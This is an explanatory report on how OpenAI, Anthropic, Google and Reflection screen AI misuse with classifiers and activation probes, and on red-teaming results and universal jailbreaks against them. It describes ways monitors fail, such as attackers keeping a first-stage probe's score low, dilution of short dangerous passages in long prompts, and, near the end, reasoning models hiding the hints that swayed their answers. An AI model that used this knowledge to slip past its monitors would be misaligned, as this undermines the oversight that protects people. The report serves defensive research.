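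Requests are harder to trace to individuals when other companies build products on OpenAI's models, because many people may use the model through one customer's account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will not retain the model's answers. OpenAI still screens them automatically, but a human reviewer would presumably have less to examine later.

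The case for relying on an account's record is strongest for novices, who would need help with many steps. OpenAI's threat model also includes experts who want help with a known threat. An expert might need only one or two missing pieces and could get them before building up a suspicious record, so recall on each answer matters much more for experts.

### What changed with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, that read the models' activations. In higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause an answer while the model is still writing it, and a separate check then decides whether to continue. The first tier also uses an activation classifier, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifier. A conversation goes to the reasoning monitor if either classifier flags it. This should raise the first tier's recall, because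 a dangerous conversation now has to get past both classifiers, but it may also send more harmless conversations to the monitor.

OpenAI now reports recall for the two tiers working together, which is more useful than separate figures. On a new set of difficult biology examples, the system's recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. Experts had checked the examples, which came from real traffic, OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic data. The result can't be compared directly with the 80% calculated for GPT-5 because the test material was different. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor itself performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

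OpenAI doesn't define "overall" recall. The figure can't be an average, because it is higher than both of the others. OpenAI probably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, and both figures came from the same conversations, overall recall would be nearly 99%. The actual figure of 94.8% would then mean that conversations with well-disguised prompts also tend to have answers that are hard to recognise as dangerous.

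GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept the same design for misuse screening. The main change was in the model's own refusals, which OpenAI measures without the monitors:

| Share of responses | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, on the most severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe, on dual-use biology requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Not wrongly refused, on harmless biology requests | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

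The difference was much larger on prompts designed to extract severe biological content, of which Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. The comparison is unfair to Sol because OpenAI's automated attackers had created the prompts specifically to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training against such attacks and does not report how much of it, if any, came from better reasoning about safety rules.

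SecureBio found lower figures when it tested the models with their safeguards on. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. Over the same period, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best performers on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

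These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of 94.8%, because recall depends on which requests count as dangerous. OpenAI measures it against its own policy, while SecureBio decides for itself which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI may deliberately allow some of the answers that count against Sol, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model gives can vary a good deal in risk.

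## Anthropic's classifiers that read activations

In January 2026, six months before OpenAI added activation classifiers to its biology screen, Anthropic published a similar design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's screen covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange, and a separate language model checks the few that score high. The paper gives the formulas used to train the screen and the results of people's attempts to break it.

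### The first version

Anthropic's earlier classifiers read only text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translated and reworded them for variety. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checked the user's request, and the other scored Claude's answer after every token so that it could stop the answer partway through.

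The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Like OpenAI, Anthropic worries more about a method that keeps working than about an occasional dangerous answer. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. They spent at least 3,000 hours on it by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

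The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version let through 4.4% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 86% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The 2025 results come from two different systems, because people attacked the stricter prototype while Anthropic measured the increases in refusals and computing power on the more lenient version.

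### Judging the answer together with the request

Neither classifier in the first version read the whole conversation, and attackers learned to exploit this weakness in the design. An answer such as "about two hours, then let it cool" could belong to a recipe or to dangerous instructions, and only the question shows which. A request can also look harmless until the model begins to answer it.

Their methods often damaged the answers too. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that damages the answers less.

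Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request, then scores the answer a few tokens at a time with the request still in its context. The researchers used their existing request classifier for this without special training. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. But the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier and had to read every answer, so the computation required rose by another 50%.

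### Why the probe comes first

To reduce computing costs, the researchers put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier. The small model read all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. As in OpenAI's first tier, false alarms at this stage had little effect on users, so the model could flag exchanges liberally.

Most of the remaining cost came from the small model. It cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, so if checking one exchange with the larger model costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange was

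1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe makes the first stage almost free. The researchers give an example using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

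In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which lowers average compute to 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving Anthropic reports. The final system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction comes from the probe, because switching the larger classifier to a newer model had already cut compute by a factor of three. Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

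Unlike OpenAI's original first stage, which looked for biology, Anthropic's looks for signs of harm, so most ordinary biology should never reach the second.

This makes the first stage's mistakes more serious. When Cunningham and colleagues tried probes as a first stage in 2025, they warned that an attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low will never face the stronger classifier. Improving the second stage would not stop such an attacker.

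### Training a probe to score an unfinished answer

The training examples have one label each, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. But the probe has to give a score at every token, before the answer is complete. At position *t*, the score is

*z*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ + *b*

where *x*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, taken from every layer and joined end to end. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and negative scores to less.

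One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers average each score with the 15 before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 before it score −3 each. The average is about −2.2, and the exchange still looks harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the evidence is weaker but consistent, and the average is 1. Averaging over a whole conversation would smooth the scores too much. Cunningham and colleagues had found that it dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long prompt, and their probe that averaged everything did worse than the smallest text classifier they tested. In the newer study, windows of around 16 tokens worked best. When deployed, the probe keeps a running average that gives older scores gradually less weight, so it needs to store only one number.

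The second change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Take two conversations that open with the same innocent question, one of which later turns dangerous. With an ordinary loss, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, because half of the conversations that start that way are labelled harmful. Yet nothing harmful has happened at that point. The researchers therefore give more weight to the positions that look most suspicious:

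*L* = Σₜ *a*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *a*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the binary cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ(*z̄*ₜ) for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − σ(*z̄*ₜ)) for a harmless one. The weights *a*ₜ add up to 1. The constant τ controls how much extra weight high scores get, and the researchers set it to 1.

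Suppose an exchange has 1,000 scored positions, of which 950 have a smoothed score of −4 and 50 have a score of 2. The 50 suspicious positions make up 5% of the text but get more than 95% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the high scores at those positions keep the loss low, and treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to it. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the loss comes from the same 50 positions, so training strongly discourages those false high scores. This weighting suits a screen that stops an answer as soon as one passage scores too high.

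The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the small text classifier it was meant to replace, and nearly as few as the larger one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers or when the researchers removed either the smoothing or the weighting.

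### Two classifiers that make different errors

In OpenAI's two-tier design, the monitor makes the final decision alone. In Anthropic's, the probe's score still counts after it has passed an exchange on:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, the classifier gives it −1, and the threshold for blocking is 0. The final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system would block the answer, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the classifier had been more confident and scored the exchange −3, the final score would have been −0.25 and the system would have allowed the answer.

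Combining two scores helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. The researchers compared how each classifier ranked the same attacks by how suspicious they looked. The two text classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the larger text classifier, even though all three had learned from the same kind of examples. If the probe or the larger text classifier gave an attack a low score, the other was therefore less likely to do the same. Averaging their scores stopped considerably more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores took more compute and helped only a little.

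The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure success, which tends to inflate the result. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well. A larger limitation is that they compared the rankings only on attacks. If both classifiers give the same harmless virology question a high score, combining them won't prevent the false alarm.

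This is the paper's best evidence that activations add something to text. The probe and the text classifier work from the same conversation, so the probe's advantage may simply be that Claude understands the conversation better than the smaller models the text classifiers are built on. The advantage is useful for screening even if this is the only reason for it.

### How the red-teaming was graded

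Red-teamers had to find one method that worked on eight questions about the weapons the screen covers. Anthropic first had models without safeguards answer each question, and a language model listed the key pieces of information in those answers. A language model then checked how many items on the list appeared in the red-teamer's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many items as the unguarded model's answer.

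A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as universal. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

This kind of marking can give credit to a wrong answer that mentions the right things, a weakness Wu and colleagues found in other automated judges. Here that error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is the safer direction. The marking can also make the opposite error, because a correct answer that takes an unusual approach might match few items on the list.

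The pass mark matters more, because a method that fully answered five questions but produced nothing on the other three would not count in the headline figure. This threshold makes sense for novices but, as with OpenAI's account checks, less so for experts who need only one answer.

### Results against the earlier systems

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
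|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. They had found four universal jailbreaks for the rebuilt first version, taking 27 hours each on average, and one for the single-exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

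The saving in computing is clearly large, but the gain in robustness over the previous system is uncertain because one vulnerability is too few to establish a rate. If the final system were as easy to break as the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the first version's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they are not, because a few skilled people make most of the discoveries.

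In the campaigns for the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the reward and gave red-teamers practice questions with marking lists. Those changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the later systems may be better than the raw comparison suggests. A cautious conclusion is that the final system takes far less compute to run and is probably at least as hard to break.

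Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the drop is only about a third when measured against its rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two text-only systems that came between it and the older design.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the new system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial run. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse about 500 of those, or one in 110. Anthropic's post describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refusals, some of which may be correct. Recall on real traffic is unknown because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges the system missed.

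### Scientists, labels and outside testers

The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though the paper doesn't give a number. The second stage should clear many of these false alarms, but the probe still has 55% of the weight there, so some of its bias could remain. As in the earlier invented example, the rate for biologists could be much higher than an overall rate of 0.05%. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a separate rate for scientific requests.

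The labels have a similar problem because they came from models. To train the probe, the researchers had another classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4, rate how harmful each exchange was. Using the original labels from the synthetic data worked about equally well, but those also came from models following the constitution. The probe therefore learned to reproduce one model's harm ratings, mostly on text that models had written. If those ratings are wrong in some area of biology, the probe will probably make the same errors, and the text classifier used alongside it may too. Another model then graded the red-teamers' answers. People wrote the constitution and the attacks, but biology experts did not check each label.

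According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This is the clearest reason for caution about the red-teaming. The final system was tested in the same kind of programme, which also found no universal jailbreak but could have missed one.

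Anthropic designed the system, chose the questions, set the pass mark and reported the results. The UK's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system, but the paper only acknowledges them and does not report their findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the government testers could see the classifiers' scores directly, which helped them refine their attacks. Testers with this access can test the system harder than bounty hunters can, and outsiders would learn more from their published results than from another thousand hours of the bounty programme.

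In its risk report for February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its classifiers since May 2025. The bounty programme and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic admitted that these took longer to fix than it had hoped. Its case for safety depends partly on fixing jailbreaks quickly, since it had earlier predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

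### A detection is not an explanation

Anthropic compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" and says that a dubious request can trigger a pattern in the activations along the lines of "this seems harmful". The comparison helps explain why a probe can work before Claude has written anything, but it suggests more than the experiments showed.

The probe produces only a score, whereas OpenAI's monitor gives written reasons and the interpretable features that Anthropic tested in 2024 have labels. A high score means only that the activations resemble those from exchanges labelled harmful. A reviewer can see where in the answer the score rose, but has to read the conversation to find out why.

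The probe also doesn't show that Claude used the information. Activations can contain a clear signal of harm that has no influence on what the model writes next. Panfilov and colleagues tested their deception probe for such influence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no similar experiment, but a screen doesn't need one, because if the signal reliably accompanies dangerous exchanges, it is useful whether or not it influences what Claude writes.

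Anthropic also argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately. The researchers tested the probe by itself only on old attacks that people had aimed at other systems. People who attacked the new system directly faced the probe and the classifier together, so their failures don't show which of the two stopped them.

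Reading activations has helped Anthropic detect misuse with little compute, but Anthropic has learned very little from it about how Claude reasons about biology. That knowledge would matter more for a capability assessment.

### Changes during 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a second, much broader set of classifiers. The existing classifiers continued to block clearly harmful chemistry and biology, while the new ones flagged biology and chemistry more generally. In Anthropic's apps, requests flagged by the new classifiers went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Customers who build their own products on the model got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. A false alarm therefore often meant a weaker answer instead of no answer, so Anthropic could accept many more false alarms.

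Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use it while work on the classifier continued. In August, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

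Dual-use research remains the difficulty. One of Anthropic's examples is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from studying toxic components of snake venom. People decide how much of this work to allow when they write the constitution, and improving the probe would not settle that question. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish recall figures from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came with any loss of safety.

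Anthropic's August post mentions classifiers for biology but doesn't specify whether they include a probe. The system card for Fable 5 describes the two-stage design, a probe followed by a language model, as the basis of the model's classifiers for hacking. The card also shows a practical drawback of reading activations, which is that each model needs its own probe. When Anthropic ran a public bounty on Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, it could reuse the text classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. Anthropic gives the difference between the probes as one reason to be cautious about the results.

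That card also reports outside tests of the design, though only for hacking. AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not yet reliably complete long ones. AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards. Still, the testers got single answers well before sustained help, as one would expect from Anthropic's pass mark.

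Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and it still does not rely on classifiers alone. Its other protections matter because a classifier can allow research that Anthropic later decides to stop, as happened in five biology cases in 2026. A classifier also screens only the traffic it runs on, and for eleven months that did not include all the traffic Anthropic meant to cover.

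## Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini and Beam

Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have published detailed error rates for probes that look for cyber misuse, meaning the use of a model to attack computer systems. Google DeepMind built its probes for Gemini, and Reflection AI built one for its open model Beam. Someone defending a system may ask for much the same help as someone attacking it, and biology screens face the same kind of problem. Both companies tested their probes on very long conversations, in which a probe can miss a short dangerous passage or raise a false alarm over a harmless one.

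### An earlier probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with language models as monitors for "high-stakes" conversations, those whose text suggests that significant harm could result. This category is much broader than misuse and could include a patient's question about symptoms. The researchers trained the probes on activations from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets.

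The probes used about a million times less compute than the language models and had an average AUC above 0.91. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was accurate enough to use alone where a false alarm would affect a user. They proposed running a probe on everything and sending the uncertain cases to a language model. Combining the two helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

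Some of the researchers' handwritten prompts exposed weaknesses in the probe. The word "emergency" set off the probe in a harmless question about using an exit door. A harmful request could also get a lower score when it followed a harmless one about planning a holiday. The harmless text in that example was half a sentence long, whereas a Gemini prompt can contain a million tokens.

### Short training texts and very long prompts

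In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 3,200 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on long prompts that were mostly computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained on short texts because the activations from long ones do not fit in the chips' memory, and including them made training 22 times as expensive.

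The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt. As Anthropic had already found, this dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage, and the probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. In simplified form, its score is

*s* = Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ) · *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

where *v*ⱼ is how harmful token *j* looks and *a*ⱼ determines how much weight it gets. Suppose each of 100 dangerous tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the dangerous ones have 99% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens they have only 10%, because the ordinary tokens are so numerous. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

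Another design, MultiMax, uses only the highest values anywhere in the prompt, so extra text cannot dilute them. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value by accident. If every token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one accidental high value. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with more scoring units flagged 82% of them.

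The researchers chose a compromise probe for further tests. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. Surrounding text cannot dilute a dangerous passage, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would in MultiMax.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
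|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Probe, attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Probe, attention, also trained on long texts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Probe, MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% |
| Probe, best ten-token run (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

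The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, and it matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash was much better at detecting attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps partly because the probe's training set contained only 41 of them. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had newly disguised, about twice the share that Flash missed.

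The running-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study missed only 1.7% of long attacks in this test but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced one similar to MultiMax. Its best design did about as well as the selected probe.

Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe scored 3.53% and the selected probe 2.64%. That difference is small given that the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. A biology team that relied on one such average could easily overlook a similar failure.

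### The pairing with a language model

The researchers also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold on the probe, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest for Flash to decide. The combination made the fewest errors when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and it could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But most of the error bars overlapped, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

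Anthropic's system sends every high probe score to a second classifier, but in this design a very high score is final. A legitimate researcher whose prompt scored very high would get no second check. For biology, where dangerous and legitimate work can look alike, Anthropic's arrangement seems better.

Google now runs misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They do not say which design Google chose or how often it raises false alarms on live traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, says Google has deployed the probe together with a language model, but Kramár and colleagues report only that probes are in use. Their study covers users' prompts but not Gemini's answers, and they say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

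### Finding where the harm begins

Beam was built for coding and agentic work, so one conversation can contain hours of ordinary work and a single harmful request. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) wanted a probe whose score would rise at that request and fall again if Beam refused. A probe cannot learn this directly from a single label for the whole conversation, because that label marks the refusal as harmful too.

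They therefore had a language model divide each conversation into parts, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. The model then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each part, using only the conversation up to that point. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the part received no label. The training set had just over a million labelled parts from 52,387 conversations, and 22% of those parts were harmful.

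At each token, the probe reduces 5,120 activations from one layer to 64 numbers and uses them to update a small memory of the conversation so far. The memory lets it use earlier instructions to interpret later ones. Because the memory has a fixed size, the computation per token does not grow as the conversation gets longer.

To test whether the type of label mattered, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes on labels for parts of a conversation and on labels for whole conversations. They measured AUC only at false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one of three comparisons, part labels raised the score from 0.641 to 0.900 for harmful requests and from 0.614 to 0.863 for harmful assistance by the model. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947). They may be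 good enough for choosing which accounts to review, but a screen that has to stop an answer partway through must locate the harm.

Even with part labels, the probe often raised its first alarm late. In the 2,828 test conversations that contained harm, the first alarm came during the first harmful part in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The probe raised no alarm in the other 6%. A late alarm can still stop an agent halfway through a long attack, but it is less useful if the first harmful answer already contains the one fact an expert needed.

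### What the 93.1% measures

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose open model that read the text and judged each part in a single attempt. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, or at most 1% in a stricter setting. The table shows the results on new conversations.

| Share flagged | Beam probe | Kimi K3 |
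|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless parts, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful parts, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Conversations containing harm, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the two monitors were almost equally good at detecting that a conversation contained harm, but the probe was much better at finding the harmful parts. Some of that advantage came from flagging more liberally, since the probe also flagged more harmless parts. It still did better than the other monitor at equal false-positive rates.

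Its false alarms were concentrated in conversations that contained harm, where it flagged 21% of the harmless parts, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of these false alarms, many appeared to be harmful, which suggests that some of the labels were wrong.

The comparison also favours the probe because the same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels. The probe had a million examples of how that procedure labels conversations, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. On a separate set of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The comparison is good evidence that a specialised probe can work on long agent conversations, but it does not show that probes are generally better than text monitors.

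The probe slowed Beam only slightly. With 64 users at once, it lowered Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra chip alongside the four that ran Beam. Counting the extra chip, output per chip fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of Beam's four chips, output fell by 4.8%, which is probably the better estimate of its overhead.

### Why 5% and 0.05% cannot be compared

The 5% setting isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's system refused. Alfano and colleagues chose 5% as the limit for a set of difficult harmless conversations, while Anthropic measured 0.05% on ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

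A screen can wrongly flag 5% of one group's harmless exchanges and still have an overall rate of 0.05%, as in the earlier example of working biologists. Alfano and colleagues measured a similar difference with their probe, which at the same thresholds flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in their main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

A flag also differs from a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, but users notice only if the second stage also finds a problem. The units differ too, because a Beam conversation typically has about 19,000 tokens and one false alarm anywhere in it counts against the whole conversation. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same traffic and report how much harm each caught.

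### What may carry over to biology

The problem of long texts will almost certainly carry over to biology, because the arithmetic is the same for any subject. Biologists may paste whole papers into a prompt, and a probe trained on short questions could miss a dangerous passage in them or raise a false alarm. It is less certain that the same probe design would work best. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on academic tasks such as judging truthfulness and sorting news, the plain attention probe did as well as any, since the training and test texts were alike. A developer would have to test several designs on biology conversations of realistic length.

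Locating the harmful part of a conversation could be even more useful in biology than in hacking. If a vaccine researcher's long conversation contains one harmful request, the screen could block that answer and allow the rest. But someone has to decide which parts of each training example are harmful, and if a language model did this, as it did for Beam, its mistakes would end up in both the training and test data.

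Training data is probably the biggest obstacle to building a similar probe for biology. The Beam probe learned from about 234,000 harmful parts, some of them from real use. When the researchers trained it only on conversations from their own synthetic campaign, it scored 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside vendors. Adding conversations from those sources to the training set raised the score to 0.836. Real harmful conversations are scarce in biology, so a probe there might do worse on real misuse than on synthetic tests. The forum post *When Benchmarks Lie* gives a similar warning about classifiers of malicious prompts, which can score very well and still fail in production if nobody has tested them on unfamiliar kinds of data.

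The thresholds should not carry over to biology. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the design they had selected missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6%. Such weights reflect a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a miss could be far worse in biology. Alfano and colleagues say that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, clear policies and evaluations, so their 93.1% does not indicate how many dangerous biology requests such a probe would catch.

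Neither study shows how well a probe works against people trying to evade it. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam, and the probe flagged 1,195 of them by the end of the answer. But an automated system had made those attacks against Beam without the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to the probe.

Reflection released Beam in October 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast*, and anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, as Pogorelec explains in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Companies that host Beam can add the probe using instructions Reflection has published, but someone planning misuse can run the model without it, however good the probe is. The developer of an open model would therefore have to find out before release whether it could give serious help with a biological weapon.

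## UK measurements of how far written reasoning can be relied on

Before a release that cannot be undone, testers may want to read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Reading it helps only if it contains the thinking that produced the answers. On 2 December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on tests of leading models before their release. They found that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor had weakened, some faster than AISI had expected.

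AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had already discussed this concern, drawing on interviews with 25 experts in the spring. The December report added measurements. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the measurements for a wider audience, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

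Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

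Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in reply, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), that a model doesn't need to write about a hint because it can follow one without working anything out. But if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, a monitor can read those steps. On this view, Chen and colleagues had tested the kind of influence that written reasoning is least likely to reveal.

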